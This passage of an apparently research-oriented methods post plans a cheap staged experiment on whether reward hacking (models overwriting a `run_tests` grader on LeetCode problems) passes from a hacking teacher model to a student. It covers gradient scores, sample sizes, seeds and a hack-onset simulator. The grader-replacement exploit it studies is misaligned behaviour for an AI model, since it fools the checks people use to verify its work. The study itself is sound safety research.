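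The adaptation's released dataset, *vgrout leetcode teacher demos*, has 126 such problems, but it can't replace the new pool. Its honest solutions came from Qwen3-8B, so we can't use them to test whether a hacking teacher's honest work passes anything on. Every response also earned the full reward of 3.5, so the dataset contains no failed attempts.

Next, the researcher measures each rollout's average log-probability per token under the untrained student, separately for the solution and for any code that replaces the grader. The replacement code should have a low log-probability, and the solutions before it should have about the same log-probability as those in honest rollouts. If the solutions differ, the student could learn a difference in style or quality along with the hack, and a gradient score could separate the two groups by that difference alone. This check would probably have shown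 that, in the adaptation, who wrote a rollout was confounded with whether it hacked.

A reasonable rule is to stop if the log-probability of the solution part alone separates 100 hacks from 100 honest rollouts with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3. Chance would rarely take the AUC outside 0.42 to 0.58. Some difference is likely, because a hack by definition contains a solution that fails the real tests. The researcher can avoid this difference by using correct solutions with an attempted hack as the hacking examples. These differ from honest correct solutions mainly in the added grader, but the teacher may write too few of them.

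Someone still has to read rollouts to find exploits that the program doesn't recognize, and a small sample can easily miss them. If a share p of the pool hacks, the chance of finding no hacks in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the hack rate when none are found. The limit is about 9% after 32 rollouts and about 1% after 300. In Countdown-Code, training data with 1.2% hacks led to heavy hacking in some students after reinforcement learning, so finding no hacks in 300 rollouts barely excludes a rate known to matter. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts with no hacks.

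### Stage 2: compare the gradients

The researcher builds the hack direction from the 20 reserved problems, then scores one hack and one honest solution on each of the other 100. The researcher also builds the 19 placebo directions, each from 20 unrelated pairs. The whole test takes about a thousand backward passes and no training.

The hack must first score higher than its honest partner in at least 61 of the 100 pairs, which an uninformative score would achieve only about 2% of the time. The hack direction must also beat the placebos, gradient size and log-probability on the same pairs. If it fails either test, the researcher drops the gradient score from the sweep but still runs stage 3, because a student can learn the hack whether or not the score detects it.

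It helps to know the highest achievable score before fixing a threshold for any other measure. Nautiyal recommends comparing the chance level, this ceiling and the intended threshold in advance. In the single-card adaptation, even a gradient direction fitted to the true labels had an F-score of only 0.57, so requiring 0.8 would have guaranteed a failure.

This stage should also produce a prediction for the next one. The researcher adds up the dot products of the teacher's honest rollouts with the hack direction, then does the same for the untrained Qwen3-4B's honest solutions to the same problems. A higher total for the teacher's solutions would suggest that they carry a trace of the hacking. The researcher then writes down the expected order of the three models in stage 3. A random guess would get the order right one time in six, so a correct prediction only weakly supports the score, but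 a wrong one can count against it if the models differ clearly.

### Stage 3: fine-tune briefly on hacks and on honest rollouts

The researcher fine-tunes one fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the 100 hacks and another on the 100 honest solutions from the same teacher, with the same settings and number of updates. A third copy stays untrained as a baseline. A hundred hacks is plausibly enough, since about 120 were enough for the model to start hacking in the adaptation's warm-up, although that warm-up used GRPO rather than SFT.

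All three models then attempt each of the 238 test problems in the environment's 2026 version once, with the training system prompt. Attempted hacks count as well as successful ones. At the known rate of 0.09%, the untrained model should produce no hacks or perhaps one. Three or more from that model would suggest a fault in the detector or the prompt, which the researcher should find before interpreting any other results.

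The researcher should stop if the student trained on hacks produces fewer than six hacks or attempts, because six against zero is the smallest gap that reaches significance here (p ≈ 0.03 in Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts). Before accepting the null, the researcher should measure how likely the student now is to open a new `run_tests` after finishing a solution to an unseen problem. If that probability has hardly changed, the training was too weak to test anything, and one repeat with more passes through the data is justified. If the repeat also fails, the sweep should not be about immediate transfer in this setup. Stage 4 still goes ahead, because it tests for delayed transfer.

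A null result in one student is also weak evidence about others. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B hacked unprompted far more often than Qwen3-32B after the same fine-tuning. A researcher who tested only the Qwen model could have concluded that such training has little effect.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent rollouts per arm is

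n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish a 2% hack rate from a 20% one, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1796 / 0.0324, or about 44 rollouts per arm. This is a slight underestimate because the formula is less accurate with so few hacks. With 44 rollouts per arm, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference about 72% of the time, and it needs a little over 50 per arm to reach 80%.

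Smaller differences take many more rollouts to detect. Telling 2% from 5% takes about 585 rollouts per arm, which is more than the number of problems in the test set. A short test is therefore suited to finding large effects, and the researcher should choose a dose high enough to produce one.

The adaptation's routing experiment shows that 32 problems are too few to settle some comparisons. The hack rate was 0.000 with the hack direction and 0.094 with a random direction, or zero and three hacks, and the exact test gives p ≈ 0.24. Significance would have required at least six hacks with the random direction. The rate without routing, 0.323, doesn't match a whole number of hacks in 32, but if the count was about ten, comparing it with the random direction gives p ≈ 0.06. The data therefore don't firmly establish that the random direction reduced hacking, or that it reduced hacking less than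 the hack direction did. The evidence that the hack direction reduced hacking, from about ten hacks to zero, is much stronger (p < 0.001).

All these calculations assume independent rollouts, and repeated samples on one problem are not independent. A model that hacks when it is stuck will tend to hack again and again on the problems it can't solve and never on the easy ones. If the researcher draws m rollouts on each of k problems, and ρ is the correlation between rollouts on the same problem, they are worth roughly

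km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rollouts. Ten samples on each of 32 problems make 320 rollouts. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, and with a correlation of 1, only 32. Zero hacks in those 320 rollouts would then still allow a rate of about 9% across problems in general.

Adding problems is therefore better than adding samples per problem, so stage 3 uses 238 problems once each. If a researcher draws several samples per problem, the simplest remedy is to compute a hack rate for each problem and compare those rates between models. Every model attempts the same problems, so the comparison can be paired, which removes much of the variation due to problem difficulty.

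### What one seed can show

Evaluating a student on more problems gives a more precise hack rate for that student, but it doesn't show how often a second student would hack after the same training with a different random seed.

Nautiyal reports three runs with identical settings in which the planted word appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of the answers to 20 test prompts. If all three models had the same true rate of 70%, sampling 20 answers from each would very rarely produce such a spread (p ≈ 0.0002 in a chi-squared test). Most of the variation must therefore come from the training runs themselves.

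The standard deviation across these three runs is 30 percentage points. If hacking varied as much, two single runs with the same treatment would typically differ by about 40 points. A researcher who trains one student per method and sees hack rates of 70% and 40% has no evidence that the methods differ. (Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it could be considerably smaller or larger in the `run_tests` environment.)

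One seed can still show that transfer happens, though it gives a poor estimate of the rate. Suppose the student trained on hacks overwrites the grader on 60 of the 238 problems (25%), while the untrained model and the student trained on honest rollouts never do. Variation between seeds would be an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3-4B practically never hacks unless taught to.

A null result from one seed is far weaker evidence, because the same training might produce hacking with other seeds. The formula for counting hacks also works for counting seeds.

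| Seeds tested, none of which hack | Share of seeds that could still hack (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

The short test can therefore start with one seed per arm, and a clear positive result is enough to stop there. If the result is null, training two more seeds of the hack-trained student is more useful than adding evaluation problems. Claiming that one treatment leads to more hacking than another requires at least four seeds of each. Even if every run in one group hacks more than every run in the other, a rank test gives p = 0.10 with three seeds per group, compared with p ≈ 0.03 with four.

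New seeds also need to vary the part of the experiment whose variation is being measured. Training three students on the same 100 rollouts shows how much results vary between training runs, but measuring the variation between teachers requires rollouts from different teachers.

### Stage 4: remove the teacher and continue with reinforcement learning

In the last stage, all three models train with GRPO for the same short period, with the loophole open and using only their own rollouts. The problems should come in the same order for each model, since the order alone can change when hacking begins. Delayed transfer would appear as hacking in one of the fine-tuned students but not in the untrained model.

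The runs must be long enough for the student's hacking to grow but too short for the untrained model to discover the hack. In the original environment, hacks overtook correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps of 256 rollouts, more than 20,000 in total. Sixty steps with the adaptation's batches of 32 produce only 1,920 rollouts, in which an untrained model should produce about two hacks or attempts. A student that hacks 2% of the time would start with about one hack every two batches. But a student that hacks once in 10,000 responses would have only a 17% chance of producing one, so a null result at this length can't rule out very rare hacking that a full run would amplify.

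Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long rare behavior takes to spread. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word, using 128 responses per step.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
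| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. A test that stopped at step 40 might have dismissed it, and the company concludes that there is no frequency below which a hack is safe. The starting frequencies of the rarest words equal one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If the company measured them by counting words in a sample of that size, they are imprecise, and the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be as high as about 0.9%. Writing a forest story is also a much simpler task than solving LeetCode problems, so the step counts don't apply directly to LeetCode.

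The adaptation's two checkpoints also show the risk of stopping early. The held-out hack rate was about zero at step 10 and reportedly about 84% at step 20, so a short test that ended at step 10 and relied on that rate alone would have missed the hacking. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the developer evaluated the step-10 model after deleting the adapter meant to absorb hacking, and the 84% conflicts with the 9% on the other card. But at step 10 the model was already hacking in about 6.6% of its training rollouts, so Stage 4 should record hacks in the training batches as well as in separate evaluations.

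Problem difficulty also affects how soon hacking appears. In other Prime Intellect experiments, the model had to follow explicit writing rules while a hidden reward favored the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the open part of the reward, which it almost never managed. It took 77 steps when the model could improve gradually on seven rules. The company mentions no repeated seeds, so smaller differences between its settings may be noise, but Wong and colleagues also saw hacking start later on easier LeetCode problems. A short test is therefore more sensitive on hard problems, but the full sweep would have to establish whether a positive result extends to easier ones.

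As the stopping criterion, the researcher could require that a fine-tuned student hacks on at least 10% of the test problems by step 60 while the untrained model stays below 2%. If neither student reaches 10%, the researcher has found no delayed transfer at this dose and length. If the untrained model hacks as early as the students, it learns the hack from the environment too quickly for this comparison to work. The researcher should decide using only the final step, because checking every five steps and stopping at the first significant difference would produce many more false positives.

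To guard against spoiled runs, Nautiyal checked that each run started from scratch and that its number of rollouts matched the total expected from the number of steps and the batch size. The checks revealed that one run had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed checkpoints from both.

### Predicting when hacking begins

*SimHack* (October 2026) presents another way to avoid long runs, using a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, and tests the simulator mainly on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with the same `run_tests` loophole.

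The simulator contains no language model. For each training problem, it stores three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. Before training, the researcher estimates them by sampling from the real model. At each simulated step, the program draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities, gives them advantages as GRPO would, and changes the probabilities of every problem. It keeps the changes as offsets Δ to the log-odds and updates them by

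g = A ⊙ Δ + b

M ← βM + (1 − β)g

Δ ← Δ + ηM

The terms A and b depend on the rollouts drawn at that step, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The term A ⊙ Δ strengthens or weakens changes already made. The term b lets a rewarded hack on one problem make hacking more likely on others. M is a running average of the updates, β sets how slowly it changes, and η follows the learning rate. Fitting the simulator to the step-by-step records of a few real runs, called reference runs, lets researchers apply it to settings they have not trained with. Repeating the simulation with new random draws gives a range of possible onsets.

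The main experiment used the simulator, fitted to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, to predict the results of eight training recipes for Qwen3-4B. The recipes differed in problem order, learning rate or number of rollouts. Each recipe also had ten real runs, and five of these were used to predict the other five as a comparison.

| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
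| Loss for the early-onset estimate (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can estimate onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a poor estimate. For one recipe, the medians of two sets of five runs differed by 45% on average. In stage 4, a student that starts hacking 20% earlier than the baseline in a single run may therefore do so because of its seed.

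The recipe with a low learning rate makes both methods look slightly more accurate on average than they are. Both have an error of exactly zero on it, probably because hacking never reached 50%, in which case the scoring rule records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator is still more accurate on six of the remaining seven recipes. But it has almost no advantage in estimating early onsets, which matter most to someone who wants to stop a run before hacking takes over.

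The authors then used the simulator to choose four problem orders from those they had designed by hand to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This shows that problem order matters a great deal, but without real runs of the rejected designs, it is hard to say how much the simulator's choice contributed.

The ten reference runs took about 133 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with about 49 hours for one run of Qwen3-4B. The simulator therefore takes as much compute as 2.7 Qwen3-4B runs, not counting the initial sampling, for which the paper gives no figure. The sampling uses 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, or about a million in total, some 20 times as many as an ordinary run. If generating rollouts takes even a fifth of a run's time, the sampling adds about 200 hours. That much compute would be justified for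 a sweep over many recipes that start from the same model, but not for a comparison of three students. Fewer samples might be enough, though a smaller sample would miss rare hacks.

In a study of transfer, every student has different weights and needs its own initial sampling. The simulator also represents each student only by three probabilities per problem, so it would predict the same onset for two students with the same starting rates, even if one had learned from a hacking teacher and would return to hacking more readily. Reference runs that start from distilled students might capture some of this difference, but *SimHack* doesn't test them.

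The paper's most useful finding for the short test is that a higher initial hack rate need not mean an earlier onset, so measuring hack rates in stage 3 can't replace running stage 4. A student trained on honest rollouts that starts with a 1% hack rate could still begin hacking in most of its responses before a student trained on hacks that starts at 5%.

### What each outcome permits

The table assumes that the researcher has kept to the stopping results and that the pool passed the checks in stage 1.

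| Outcome | What the researcher may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The hack direction does no better than the controls | This score doesn't detect the hack in this pool | Leave it out of the sweep and continue with stage 3 |
| Only the student trained on hacks overwrites the grader in stage 3 | Demonstrated hacks can transfer to this student | Run the sweep over doses and filters |
| The student trained on honest rollouts hacks too | Removing the hacks may not be enough | Add a student trained on an honest teacher's solutions, then one from another model family |
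| No student hacks in stage 3, but one hacks before the baseline in stage 4 | Delayed transfer is likely | Repeat with more seeds, and include reinforcement learning in every arm of the sweep |
| All three models start hacking at about the same time in stage 4 | Nothing about transfer, because the environment teaches the hack unaided | Use easier problems or Countdown-Code, or compare onsets over many seeds |
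| No model hacks in either stage | No large effect appeared at this dose and length in this model | Raise the dose once, then change the student or cancel the sweep |

If even one student clearly hacks after learning from the teacher, that is enough to show that transfer can happen. A null result is evidence only about the dose, training length and model tested, and it is weak evidence if the test used a single seed. It can justify spending the money elsewhere, but it isn't enough to claim that hacking doesn't transfer.

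The third outcome needs careful interpretation because the baseline has had no fine-tuning, and training on any set of short solutions might make a model write its own tests more often. Comparing against a student trained on an honest Qwen3-4B's solutions to the same problems would check for this. Adding that student only after a surprising result would take less compute than including it from the start.

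### Whether the test pays for itself

If each of the three arms takes five hours, mostly in stage 4, the test takes 15 hours. If the planned sweep has 15 runs of 40 hours, about what a full run takes on the single card, it takes 600 hours. A test that has probability p of preventing a worthless sweep, by getting it canceled or corrected, saves 600p hours on average. It therefore saves more time than it takes when p is above 15/600, or 2.5%. The calculation leaves out training the teacher because the sweep needs a teacher anyway.

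The threshold rises under less favorable assumptions. With three seeds per arm, the test takes 45 hours and the threshold is 7.5%. If the researcher would have noticed the mistake after the first two runs of the sweep, the test saves only the 80 hours those runs take, and the original 15-hour test has to catch a mistake about 19% of the time. A test can also do harm if its result leads the researcher to cancel a sweep that would have found something. With 80% power, it misses one real effect in five, which is a good reason to raise the dose after a null result before giving up.

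Published accounts suggest that such mistakes are much more common than one in 40, although projects that describe their mistakes are not a random sample. The adaptation's developer compared routing directions in a setup where even a direction based on vampires and werewolves got a perfect score. Nautiyal had to discard gradients that left out the relevant weights. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with little success, and switched to GPT-OSS-20B only after its fine-tuning experiment. Running that small experiment first could have made most of the earlier runs unnecessary.

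Some faults can show up in a run much shorter than five hours. Prime Intellect reports an experiment on its one-billion-parameter model that took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. An experiment that small can't show what Qwen3-4B will learn from a hacking teacher, but it can reveal a broken reward, a wrong sign or a logging error before stage 4 begins. Stages 1 and 2 are similarly cheap because they involve no training, so the researcher should finish both before committing to any of the three arms.
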